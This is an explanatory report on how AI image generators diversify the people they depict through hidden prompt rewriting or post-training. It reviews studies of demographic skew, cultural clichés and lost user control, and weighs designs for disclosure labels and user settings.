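OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and reported two measures of variety. The first is the share of prompts that produced more than one gender, race or skin tone across the 20 runs. The second is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the results are spread over the categories. It is 0 when every result falls into one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. For two genders with shares p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

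| Trait and type of prompt | Prompts with more than one result, DALL·E 3 | Prompts with more than one result, 4o | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, individuals | 35% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Gender, groups | 95% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race, individuals | 52% | 85% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Race, groups | 80% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Skin tone, individuals | 61% | 96% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
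| Skin tone, groups | 89% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.61 |

4o did better on every line. The rise from 52% to 85% for race is large, but this measure counts a prompt as varied whether it produces 19 white doctors and one Black doctor or ten of each. Entropy distinguishes these cases, and for the race of individuals it was still only 0.36.

For 54% of prompts, the model produced the same gender in all 20 images. If every prompt had carried the overall odds of 79% male, fewer than 1% would have done so. For most prompts, then, the model almost always produced the same gender, and much of the overall variety came from differences between prompts. The entropy of 0.27 is consistent with this, because a set of 19 men and one woman would score 0.29.

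A user would see the model keep drawing the same kind of person for a given job, even if its overall statistics look more balanced.

The two measures also don't show which groups the model draws more often. The share of Black people among the individuals rose from 0% with DALL·E 3 to 19% with 4o, while the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. Southeast Asian people made up less than 1% with both models. The variety scores still rose, because they depend on how evenly the people are spread across groups, regardless of which groups gain or lose share.

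OpenAI treats more variety as better on these prompts but does not claim that any one balance of gender or race is correct. It also didn't expect its results to reach either end of the entropy scale. A perfect score for race would require equal shares for all seven categories, which would not match the population of the world or of most countries. The measures can therefore show that a model has become more varied, but not whether it has reached a particular target, such as the make-up of a profession. OpenAI tested historically specific prompts separately and wanted no variation in those results.

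### The control that OpenAI says users have

In the same addendum, OpenAI says users have "further control over the default model behavior" through personalisation settings and explicit wording. Its evaluations also aimed to test whether the model followed users' preferences, but the section on bias has no figures on how well either method works.

Naming a trait is the more direct method. It requires no knowledge of the system and works for users who know what the person should look like. It is less useful to users who have no particular person in mind but don't want the developer to change which traits are likely to appear. If they ask only for "a doctor", they are using the kind of prompt that triggers diversification.

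Explicit wording can also fail. Popular AI describes a September 2025 complaint about Adobe's image generator, Firefly. The user wanted historical and sociological illustrations and reported getting unwanted mixtures of people despite explicit instructions. An expert in Adobe's user forum had seen similar results and suggested describing ethnicity in more detail. This single complaint can't show whether Adobe rewrote the prompt, trained the model to vary people or did neither. But Dai and colleagues also found that models sometimes fail to follow an explicit request, especially when it goes against a strong stereotype.

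Personalisation settings could in principle let users save a general rule, such as "Don't add ethnicity unless I ask" or "Show a wide range of people". If a language model rewrites the user's prompts, the rule could change the text that the image model receives. If a tendency in the pictures comes from post-training, the rule would have to counteract it, and there may be no revised prompt to check. The user would then have to make many pictures before and after saving the rule to see its effect, much as OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times.

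OpenAI also said its "eventual goal" was for under-specified prompts to produce pictures that are "more localized to any one user's particular location". The prompt "a doctor" might then produce mostly Black people for a user in Lagos and mostly white people for a user in Oslo. Many users might prefer that to a single worldwide default, but each would see only their own version, so without disclosure they wouldn't learn that their location had affected the picture. OpenAI did not say when it would introduce this or whether users would be able to switch it off.

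### What the system cards of 2026 leave out

In the addendum, OpenAI planned to improve the results through post-training "in the coming months" and named the two measures of variety as its key metrics for progress on gender. Its system cards for the next two major versions of ChatGPT Images don't report either measure, have no section on demographic representation, and don't mention adapting the people in images to the user's location. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published in April 2026, covers harmful pictures, biological risks and ways to identify AI-made images. The September card for version 2.5 covers the same subjects in more detail.

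The safety tests in these cards can't detect demographic skew, because they judge pictures one at a time. For version 2.5, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how many would have reached the user. In the hate category, the figure was 0.36% for both new models. A picture of a white male doctor breaks no rule, so it would pass such a test. Skew appears only when someone counts the doctors across many pictures, as OpenAI did in 2025.

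The newer card also gives less information about how training data affects representation. OpenAI says it filtered the data for version 2.5 to reduce harmful and sensitive content. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI acknowledged that the broad filters used for DALL·E 2 had led to fewer pictures of women, and said it had loosened them for DALL·E 3. The 2026 card doesn't address whether the newer filters have a similar effect.

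OpenAI may still be intervening even though the section is missing. It could have kept its plan to train on more diverse examples and stopped reporting the results, or it could have dropped the plan. Dai and colleagues found frequent stereotypes in pictures from GPT Image 2, the model that OpenAI offers developers under that name, so outsiders can't assume that the problem has gone away. Their test can detect a skew, but it can't show whether an intervention reduced it.

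The 2.0 card discloses one way the system departs from users' requests. OpenAI trained the model's thinking mode, which reasons before drawing, to turn some harmful requests into safe ones. But the company gave no comparable account of how the system chooses a person's race or gender when the user doesn't specify them.

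## What does a visible revised prompt reveal, and what does it miss?

A developer who asked DALL·E 3 for a child named Kate making pizza could compare the request with the revised prompt that came back with the picture. In the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, the developer complained about the ethnicities the system had given Kate and her friends. The system made other changes too. In the request, Kate mixes the dough while her friends surround her, but in the revised prompt all the children cook. The system also removed Kate's name and specified four friends, though the developer had not given a number.

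The revised prompt also showed that the system had specified the children's backgrounds. From the picture alone, a viewer couldn't have ruled out the image model's training or chance as the cause.

Correcting the result was harder than noticing it. The developer asked how to keep ethnicity out of the prompt altogether, and the first reply was "No." Another user suggested stating each child's ethnicity, because the system filled in only what the original prompt left open. But the developer wanted the image model to make that choice. The workaround also does little for an app that passes on its customers' prompts, since the app's maker doesn't know whom the customers have in mind.

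Revised prompts can also show that a practice has continued. By January 2024 OpenAI had removed the diversification rule from ChatGPT's system prompt, yet a year later DALL·E 3 was still diversifying the people in images that developers requested through the API. When Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues asked it for "a family" in January 2025, the revised prompt described an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children, who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. The rewriter seems to have picked each person's ethnicity independently. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) reports that, in 1,030 revised prompts collected from the same API, the rewriter added "diverse" more often than any other word. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT's leaked instructions would have missed that the practice continued, because the API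 probably used different instructions.

### Stock details across thousands of prompts

A single revised prompt can't show whether its additions are typical. To find patterns, Urman and colleagues collected many revised prompts for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday scenes, such as "a living room", on 14 subjects that included housing, work, politics and policing. They also made 31 versions of each prompt, each naming a place and written in a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. With the originals, this gave them 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

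The team sent these prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They had planned to test xAI's system too, but around March 2026 its API began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt.

Their first measure, contextual markedness, captures how far naming a place moves the revised prompt from the default. Software turns the revised prompt for "a living room" into a list of numbers, *a*, that represents its meaning, and the revised prompt for "a living room in Italy" into a second list, *b*. The cosine similarity of *a* and *b* is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common.

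cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

markedness = 1 − cos(*a*, *b*)

Each place's score is the average of this over all the prompts for that place. The United States scored lowest on all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL·E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. So when a user names no place, the rewriter's output is closest to what it would write for the US.

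A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Morocco should differ from one in Ohio. The scores also reflect more than differences between places. A rewriter words things differently each time it runs, so even two revisions of the same prompt would score above zero. DALL·E 3 also diversified the people in some of the default texts, as the family example shows. If it did this for American families but not for Finnish ones, that would account for part of the gap, and the score can't separate it from a difference in scenery.

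The second measure, cultural flattening, captures whether the rewriter uses the same few details for a place whatever the subject. Urman and colleagues listed the words that the rewriter had added and gave each one a TF-IDF score. This score is high for a word that the rewriter adds often for one place and rarely for others. They counted a word as distinctive if its score was in the top quarter for that system, and combined two fractions:

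prevalence = distinctive words added for the place / all different words added for the place

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words / all prompts for the place

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

If 18% of the words added for a country are distinctive and 90% of its prompts gain at least one of the top ten words, its flattening score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54. The highest score in the study was 0.55, for Finland on GPT-Image with prompts in Swedish. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in German, French and Italian on all three systems. For the Swiss and Nordic prompts, only 15% to 22% of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts.

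Many of those words were clichés. Prompts about Finland got snow, pine and birch, even when the subject was advertising or politics. Switzerland prompts got the Alps, chalets and fondue, Egypt prompts got pyramids and sphinxes, and Mexico prompts got sombreros and mariachi bands. When the team asked GPT-Image for a lawyer in Finland, the revised prompt placed the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings. DALL·E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree to a prompt for an Australian opposition politician.

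A person who saw only the lawyer's revised prompt might think the snow was a reasonable detail. It becomes a stereotype when it recurs across prompts, and users can't see that pattern unless someone publishes many revised prompts together.

### Do the added words change the pictures?

Image models might draw pyramids for Egypt even when the prompt doesn't mention them. To isolate the effect of rewriting, Urman and colleagues gave two open image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions, keeping all other settings the same. They used only English prompts, for the US, the UK, Australia and India. Another AI model then described every picture so that the team could count details. The team checked 150 descriptions of pictures from their main collection by hand and found no invented cultural details.

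| Word in the descriptions | Country | Image model | Pictures from original prompts | Pictures from revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "union" (as in Union Jack) | UK | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| "union" | UK | SDXL | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| "desert" | Australia | Flux | 0% | 14.3% |
| "desert" | Australia | SDXL | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| "suburban" | US | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| "kurta" (a long shirt) | India | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
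| "unpaved" | India | SDXL | 6.7% | 0% |

Because the image model was the same in both conditions, the revised text must have caused the differences. Rewriting made 13 to 15 words per model significantly more common and only one or two less common. On Flux, markedness also rose significantly for every country, and on SDXL it did so for every country except India.

The images of India show that the rewriter isn't the only source of stereotypes. The image models already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. With the original prompts, SDXL's pictures also included unpaved ground and barefoot people, which viewers could see as stereotypes of poverty. These details faded or disappeared with the revised prompts. Turning off a rewriter would therefore remove some clichés and bring back others.

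This experiment tested one rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model the researchers chose, so it doesn't prove that DALL·E 3's or Imagen's revisions have the same effect. A further test with Switzerland separated the effect of rewriting from that of translation, and the rewriter again added details such as fondue and lederhosen.

The team measured how rewriting treats places and did not count people by race or gender. They suggest applying the same method to gender, for example by checking whether revised prompts about women use a narrower vocabulary. For diversification, the results so far show only that words a rewriter adds can change what an image model draws. Words such as "South Asian woman" probably do too, but the study can't show how often or how strongly.

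### When rewriting gets in the user's way

Rewriting can also take away control over details that users chose on purpose. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this loss in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026). Their experiment, the image-copying one that Popular AI described, had 1,893 participants in the published version. Each saw one of 15 target images from marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, and wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce it. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8.

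The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three systems without saying which: DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with OpenAI's usual prompt rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the user's words alone. They scored each generated picture with CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers, by calculating the cosine similarity between the picture's list and its target's.

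DALL·E 3 without the usual prompt rewriting beat DALL·E 2 by 0.0164 on this scale. With rewriting, its lead was only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of the advantage (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). When the researchers read some of the revised prompts, they found added details and changed phrasing that did not fit the target.

The figure of 58% makes the effect sound larger than it was. DALL·E 3's whole advantage was 0.19 standard deviations, so rewriting reduced it by about 0.11. But the hidden instruction reduced rewriting and didn't stop it entirely, so a comparison with no rewriting might have shown a bigger loss.

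Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, described only this copying task. By December 2025 Jahani and colleagues had added a second experiment, which also appears in the version *Information Systems Research* published in April 2026. The 58% figure did not change, but the conclusion became less negative about rewriting.

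In the new experiment, 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs, including one for a family brewery that had to show a pine tree, hops and barley. Rewriting raised the quality score by 3.2%, but the confidence interval ran from −5.6% to 12.1%, so it may have made no difference. The scores came from a language model that compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos. People also judged about 19,000 pairs and often disagreed with one another.

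Hidden rewriting can hurt people who want a particular picture, while people with a looser goal may lose little. A teacher who needs a specific historical scene is like the participants in Jahani and colleagues' study who copied an image, and someone who asks for "a doctor" and has no preference is more like the logo designers. These are only analogies, because the study measured rewriting in general and did not examine the race or gender of anyone in the pictures.

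The experiments also didn't test whether disclosure would help, because no participant saw a revised prompt or knew that the system might have changed their words. The researchers could have shown one group the revised text to test whether those people spotted unwanted details and regained some of the lost accuracy.

### When the picture departs from the text

Reading the revised prompt helps users less if the picture doesn't match it. Alsudais's data can be used to estimate how well one word in the prompt predicts what the picture shows. The study covered 206 nationalities and five activities, such as cooking and jogging, and Alsudais labelled each picture by whether anyone in it wore traditional dress. For DALL·E 3, the word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for pictures with such dress and 16.6% of those for pictures without it.

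| | Traditional dress in the picture | No traditional dress |
|---|---|---|
| "Traditional" in the revised prompt | 161 | 118 |
| No "traditional" in the revised prompt | 159 | 592 |

The word "traditional" in a revised prompt made traditional dress much more likely, but a user who looked only for that word would have missed half of the pictures that showed such dress. In 118 other cases, the revised prompt included the word but the picture showed no traditional dress. Not all of these mismatches are failures of the image model, since a revised prompt can mention a traditional dish instead of traditional clothes, or name a garment without calling it traditional. Even so, users would need to read the whole revised prompt and then look closely at the picture.

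Google's Gemini 3 Pro returned no revised prompts in the same study, yet 26% of its pictures showed traditional dress, compared with 31% for DALL·E 3. It also put people in clothes unsuitable for football or jogging in 18% of pictures, compared with 14% for DALL·E 3. Without a revised prompt, nobody outside Google can tell whether the clothing came from a rewriter or the image model.

Software cannot yet reliably replace a person looking at the pictures. Alsudais had three AI models score how well each picture matched the original prompt. On average, all three gave higher scores to pictures with traditional dress, although no prompt specified it. An automatic check of this kind could therefore rate a picture as a good match because it is stereotyped.

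An image model can also carry out a demographic instruction badly. *DebiasPI* (2025) tested DALL·E 3 with lists of attributes that included race, or both race and gender. In 93 of 200 cases, the model drew two panels showing a person before and after career success, sometimes with a different race or gender in each. In the 14 pictures where skin tone changed, the successful person always had the lighter skin. The prompt specified one person, so reading it would not have warned a user about these errors.

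The same wording can also affect different models differently. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (2025) tested fairness wording on five image models and found effects ranging from small changes to overcorrection. With this wording added, DALL·E 3 drew only women as CEOs and software engineers, and Grok 2 drew few or no white people in several occupations, while FLUX.1-dev changed much less. A user who read the added wording would know what the developer was aiming for but could not predict who would appear.

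In other cases the revised prompt leaves a trait open, and the image model fills it in. When Urman and colleagues asked Imagen for "a couple", the revised prompt specified a man and a woman on a beach at sunset. It gave their hair colour and clothes but not their race. A user who read it could see that the system had taken "a couple" to mean a man and a woman, but not what race the image model would make them.

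Details that seem unrelated to demographics can also affect who appears. Park and colleagues tested eight image models on job titles, the same titles with one trait added, and longer descriptions. They scored only the traits that the prompt left open, and found that the skew grew as prompts became more detailed. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced blonde white women. A rewriter that adds a gender to make its pictures more varied may make them less varied in race, and the revised prompt would not show that.

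An accurate revised prompt can mislead users when the developer has intervened through post-training, which adds no text to the prompt. If the developer trained the image model to vary the people it draws, users who see only "a doctor" in the revised prompt would reasonably conclude that the system had not intervened.

### The reasons behind a change, and the people who read it

A revised prompt shows the changes but not the reasons for them. OpenAI also used rewriting for safety and moderation, according to The Decoder, so one text can combine edits made for several purposes. In Kate's case, a diversification rule probably added the ethnicities, and a privacy rule probably removed her name. "Colorful" became "vibrant", perhaps because the language model was paraphrasing. The developer first thought the whole rewrite was a safety measure and then had to work out which edits had other causes.

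A visible revised prompt doesn't show why the rewriter made a change. If the rewriter changes "a nurse" to "a Filipino woman working as a nurse", it may have been following an instruction to vary the people in images, or it may have repeated a stereotype about who becomes a nurse. Users who object to one might accept the other. To tell them apart, users would need the developer's instructions or many revised prompts for the same request.

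Developers could have the rewriter explain each change it makes. *Ethical-Lens* (2024), a research system for making open image models safer, has a language model check prompts for gaps that could lead to gender, race or age bias. Its instructions require the model to explain its changes before writing the revised prompt, and a product could show users both. However, the explanation would come from the same language model as the edit, and it could be plausible without giving the real reason. A fixed note from the developer, linked to the rule that triggered the change, would be easier to trust but would cover only changes the developer had planned.

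Even a well-explained revised prompt helps only those who read it, and none of these researchers measured how many people do. Some evidence suggests that few do. The developer in the forum found the revised prompt by accident. Alsudais analysed more than a thousand revised prompts but was unsure whether people could see them in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, although Willison had explained in 2023 how to open them with a click.

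Long revised prompts may also put people off. Imagen expanded "a couple" into about 120 words, most of them about clothes, sunlight and waves. A reader who wants to know whether the system added a gender or an ethnicity has to find a few words in that description. Kate's revised prompt was much shorter and had only five additions, so they were easy to spot.

Some users would also have to read the revised prompt in a foreign language. DALL·E 3 and Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language the request was in. A Finnish speaker who asked DALL·E 3 in Finnish for an image of a lawyer would have needed to read English to find out what the system had added. GPT-Image returned 53% of its revised prompts in languages other than English, but the share varied from none to all depending on the language, the country and the subject.

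## How could an image be labelled when variation was added, and would the label undo the effect?

A label could show users only the words in a revised prompt that describe people, so they wouldn't have to open the full text. How much the label can accurately show depends on where the system made the change. Developers may worry that users who learn about the change will reverse or resent it.

### Where a label could go

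| Form | Who sees it | Does it survive sharing? | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence beside the image | Everyone who makes a picture in the app | No, unless the app repeats it on the shared page | That diversification ran for this request, and which traits it set |
| The revised prompt with added traits highlighted | Users who open it | Only if someone copies the text | Both prompts, and which of the new words describe people |
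| A note in the file's metadata | People whose software displays it | Sometimes | The same as for the sentence |
| A standing notice in the settings | Users who go looking for it | No | Only that the product diversifies some pictures |

The sentence is the hardest label to miss, but it stays in the app. If a user pastes the picture of the doctor into a slide, the audience won't see the label. Printing the sentence inside the picture would solve this, but it would spoil the picture for most purposes.

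Metadata is information stored in an image file with the picture, such as the date of a photograph. It stays in the original file, but a screenshot doesn't copy it and some websites remove it from uploads. DALL·E 3 accidentally did something similar by putting the revised prompt in the name of the saved file, where it stayed until somebody renamed the file. The marks that some laws require on AI-generated images show that a picture is AI-made, but not how the system chose the person in it.

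Software can highlight the words added to a prompt by comparing it with the expanded version. But in a 120-word expansion of "a couple", nearly every word is new, so the software also has to pick out the words that describe people. Some cases are still hard. When DALL·E 3 turned a child named Kate into "a jubilant Caucasian girl", "girl" arguably followed from her name, but "Caucasian" did not. Software using a simple list of gender and ethnic terms would highlight both.

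A standing notice requires the least knowledge but also reveals the least. It can go out of date, as OpenAI's 2022 statement about weighting by world population did.

Shape of AI, an online catalogue of design patterns for AI products, points out that users can also ask ChatGPT for its revised prompt, but only people who already suspect a change will ask.

### A label for "a doctor at work"

Suppose the rewriter has turned "a doctor at work" into a request for a South Asian woman in her fifties. The sentence beside the picture could be:

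> You didn't describe the doctor, so we asked for a South Asian woman in her fifties. We vary these details so that doctors don't all look alike.

Two buttons could follow, "Change the doctor" and "Use my exact words".

The label uses "we asked for" instead of "this picture shows" because image models don't always draw what the revised prompt specifies. This wording also avoids claiming that the doctor would have had different traits without the request, which nobody can know from one picture. The second sentence gives the reason for requesting those traits, which a revised prompt leaves out. The developer would write both sentences in advance, and software would fill in the traits.

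To label an image when variation was added, the system needs a record of the traits it set. This record is most reliable when ordinary code picks the traits at random and passes them to the model that rewrites the prompt. ChatGPT's instructions for DALL·E 3 left the choice to the language model, which would have had to list its own additions.

The label also has to appear whenever diversification ran, even if the code picked a white man in his forties as the doctor. Labelling only the less expected results would present women and non-white people as artificial doctors and white men as the natural ones.

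Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests products or films, gives some idea of what people want explained. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students at a large US university, half of them in computing or related subjects. The students discussed how Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to borrowers without access to ordinary finance, might explain recommendations that gave overlooked borrowers more exposure for the sake of fairness.

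Very few participants had thought about fairness to the people or sellers being recommended. Most wanted the organisation to describe its fairness goals somewhere. Several preferred one explanation for the whole site, with room for more detail, such as why a region was short of loans. The team also discussed a separate note on each recommendation, and one student wanted any such text to be "short, concise and in digestible pieces".

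Another student found the practice "manipulative in some sort of way" and suggested that the site briefly explain that it had changed its recommendations, then show the whole list without singling anyone out. Applied to image generators, this approach would put one sentence above a set of four pictures of doctors rather than a label on each one.

These were young volunteers talking about a feature that Kiva hadn't built, and people may no longer read what they asked for in an interview by the time they reach their hundredth picture. Kiva's change is also easier to explain because it could get a real borrower a loan. The people in a generated picture gain nothing from being shown, so the reason given on the label has to be a more diffuse benefit.

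### When the variation comes from post-training

If the developer has trained the image model itself to vary the people it depicts, the model turns the prompt "a doctor at work" directly into a picture. No separate step sets the doctor's traits, so there is no added trait to state in the label.

Suppose that post-training raises the share of women in a model's pictures of doctors from 10% to 30%. Of 100 pictures, 30 would now show women, but about 10 of those would have shown women anyway. If the developer put the label "we varied this doctor" on every picture of a woman, about a third of the labels would be wrong, and nobody could tell which ones. The developer could run the prompt through an older version of the model to compare. That would mean generating an extra picture, and because the same prompt gives a different doctor each time, a single comparison would prove little.

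An honest label would have to be vaguer, such as "We trained this model to show a wider range of people. We can't tell whether that affected this picture." This would be equally true of every person the model draws whose appearance the prompt didn't describe. The label would in effect be a general disclosure placed next to the image, and people would probably soon stop reading it.

A notice based on the pictures could be more informative. *DebiasPI*, the research system that steers DALL·E 3 with lists of attributes, also tracks the people in the resulting images and shows users, such as a newsroom editor illustrating articles, how the mix they got compares with the mix they wanted. A consumer app could report that 14 of the last 20 doctors a user generated appeared to be men. Such a tally works whether the mix results from a rewriter, post-training or the model's defaults. However, it depends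 on judging race and gender from appearance, and it isn't useful to someone who makes a single picture.

### Would users reverse the change?

No published experiment seems to have tested a label on diversified images, and Jahani and colleagues told none of their participants about the rewriting. A direct test would show some users a diversified image with a label and others the same image without one, then count how many in each group asked for a different person.

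The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from research on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The most common kind is a default, an option that applies unless the person picks another. A diversified picture is like a default because the user gets it without asking and keeps it unless they act. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges "typically work best in the dark", which raises the concern that a label would undo the effect of the added variation.

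Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested this with a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, with a mean age of about 50. (The paper gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form had answers already ticked, which randomly favoured either comfort or prolonging life. Some people learned about the ticked answers before they filled in the form and others afterwards. Everyone then filled in a blank form.

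| When people made the choice | Chose comfort when it was the default | Chose comfort when prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Again on a blank form, having learned about the default afterwards | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Averaged across the five treatments, the default still worked after a warning, as Loewenstein and colleagues stress. But the gap was about two-fifths smaller, and dialysis was the only individual treatment that still showed a statistically significant effect. Much of the effect remained in the last row, which is the closest to a label under a finished picture because people learned what had happened and could then choose again at no extra effort.

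The form also asked about people's overall goal for their care. Most firmly preferred comfort, and neither the default nor the warning changed that. Someone who wants a particular doctor probably has a similarly firm preference and will ask for that doctor with or without a label.

An experiment with real money, published by Hendrik Bruns and others in 2018, gave a more reassuring result. In Rotterdam and Hamburg, 498 students received €10 each and could give any of it to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits. They gave €1.82 on average without a default and €2.95 when a button was preset to €8. With the same default, the average was €3.04 among students told that the preset amount might influence them, €2.92 among those told it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and €2.85 among those told both. None of the differences among the groups with the button was statistically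 significant, but the two groups told its purpose had only about 40 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants, including that experiment. People followed disclosed nudges slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.01 to 0.23). Two corrections for the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduced the difference to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. In the experiments that also had a group with no nudge, disclosure made no detectable difference. Some of the positive effect may come from disclosure messages that also asked people to help the researchers. These results suggest that disclosure usually doesn't undo a default's effect, but the evidence that it strengthens the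 effect is weak.

Disclosure does occasionally weaken a nudge. Michaelsen's review *Transparency and nudging* (2024) describes an experiment by Gråd and others in which disclosure cut the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. Michaelsen also suspects that disclosure often changes nothing because people don't take it in. In several experiments, about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. An unread image label would leave the effect of diversification intact without informing anyone.

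These results apply only partly to images. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects that Bruns and colleagues analysed, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The disclosures mostly concerned charity, health or unpaid work, and race and gender may provoke stronger reactions than a preset donation.

Interviews suggest that some users would be tempted to undo the added variation. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite prompts to reduce stereotypes, then showed 17 people pictures made from the original and rewritten prompts. Participants said they valued diversity, but often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had expected. One was satisfied with light-skinned, Western-looking women for "a beautiful person" until they saw the more varied set, which they preferred.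 So a user who can see both versions may not choose the default. The participants didn't know that a system had added the variety, or even that the pictures were AI-generated, so the interviews can't show what effect a label would have had.

Diversification could also survive a fair number of reversals. Suppose a generator's default is 10% female doctors and diversification raises that to 50%. If a fifth of the users who get a woman press "Use my exact words", and nobody who gets a man does, the final share of women is

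0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.41

The label would have undone 9 of the 40 percentage points gained. The share of women would fall back to 10% only if almost nine in ten of the users who got a woman pressed the button.

### Resentment and trust

People may keep the picture and still think less of the company. The students in Rotterdam and Hamburg reported no more anger, and no greater sense of a threat to their freedom, when the experimenters disclosed the default. But timing seems to matter. Michaelsen cites two experiments in which people thought less of whoever had set the default when they learned about it after choosing, while other experiments found no such change when people learned beforehand. A label under a finished picture comes afterwards, so a developer could reduce this problem by showing a short notice before the user's first picture of a person and using the label only for the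 details.

Not telling users carries a similar risk, since they may find out by themselves. Shape of AI warns that people who discover hidden changes to their prompts can become confused and lose trust. It offers no data, but the developer who found the ethnicities of Kate's friends by chance reacted much as it predicts.

Giving the reason for the added variation could also lower trust by revealing the generator's bias. A sentence about avoiding doctors who all look alike implies that the generator would otherwise draw them that way. *GLEaN* (2026) measured attitudes before and after people saw evidence of bias in an image generator. Average trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13, and belief that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people who better understood charts explaining a biased model trusted it less, largely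 because they saw more bias in it. Both studies concern the bias itself, whereas a label would also mention a remedy. Some loss of trust would be justified, since the generators do have these biases.

The reason given in a label may not persuade people who doubt there is a problem. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), researchers told some participants outright that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups. Those participants rated hiring procedures as slightly less fair, but their other judgments of hiring's fairness didn't change. A brief explanation under an image is unlikely to have a larger effect.

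Longer explanations also have drawbacks. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave people making parole decisions an explanation of the bias in an AI's advice. The participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, which the researchers considered a high degree of understanding. The visual explanations also risked making the tool harder to use. Parole decisions justify more effort than a picture of a doctor, so an image label probably has to work in a sentence or two.

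None of this measures resentment among the people most likely to feel it. The loudest complaints about Gemini came from users who thought it was leaving out white people, and only two of the 17 people Barve and colleagues interviewed were white.

### What other viewers take from the picture

Diversification is also meant to affect people who see an image but didn't write the prompt, by changing who they picture as a doctor. A label could weaken that effect if viewers discounted the image once they knew variation had been added.

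*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) comes closest to testing whether a label would undo the effect. In four survey experiments, participants looked at six AI-generated faces and answered questions about each, then a broader question. The faces influenced answers to the broader question, and labelling the faces as AI-generated made no detectable difference. The researchers planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

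Their label marked the picture only as AI-made. A label such as "We asked for a South Asian woman" is more specific. Viewers would learn from it that a rule determined the doctor's gender and ethnicity, which are therefore no evidence of who works in hospitals. They might discount that picture more than one marked only as AI-made. But most people who see a shared image would never see the label, because it would have stayed in the app.

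## How would a diversification setting work, and what happens when people have one?

A diversification setting would let users decide beforehand whether and how the system varies the people it draws, whereas a label discloses a change the system has already made. Existing switches for prompt rewriting don't offer this choice, because they also control the scenery, the lighting and everything else a rewriter adds.

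### What the user would be choosing

Even a simple on/off switch involves five decisions. The developer makes any that the user doesn't.

| Decision | Main options | Example for "a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | On or off, or a slider | A slider from the model's usual doctors to an even mix |
| Scope | One request, or everything the account makes | Vary the doctors in a brochure but not in the next picture |
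| Traits | Gender, ethnicity, skin tone, age and others | Vary gender but keep every doctor in their fifties |
| Target | Equal shares, the local population, occupation statistics or the user's own figures | Half women, or the share of women among the country's doctors |
| Default | On, off, or no setting until the user picks one | What someone gets who never opens the menu |

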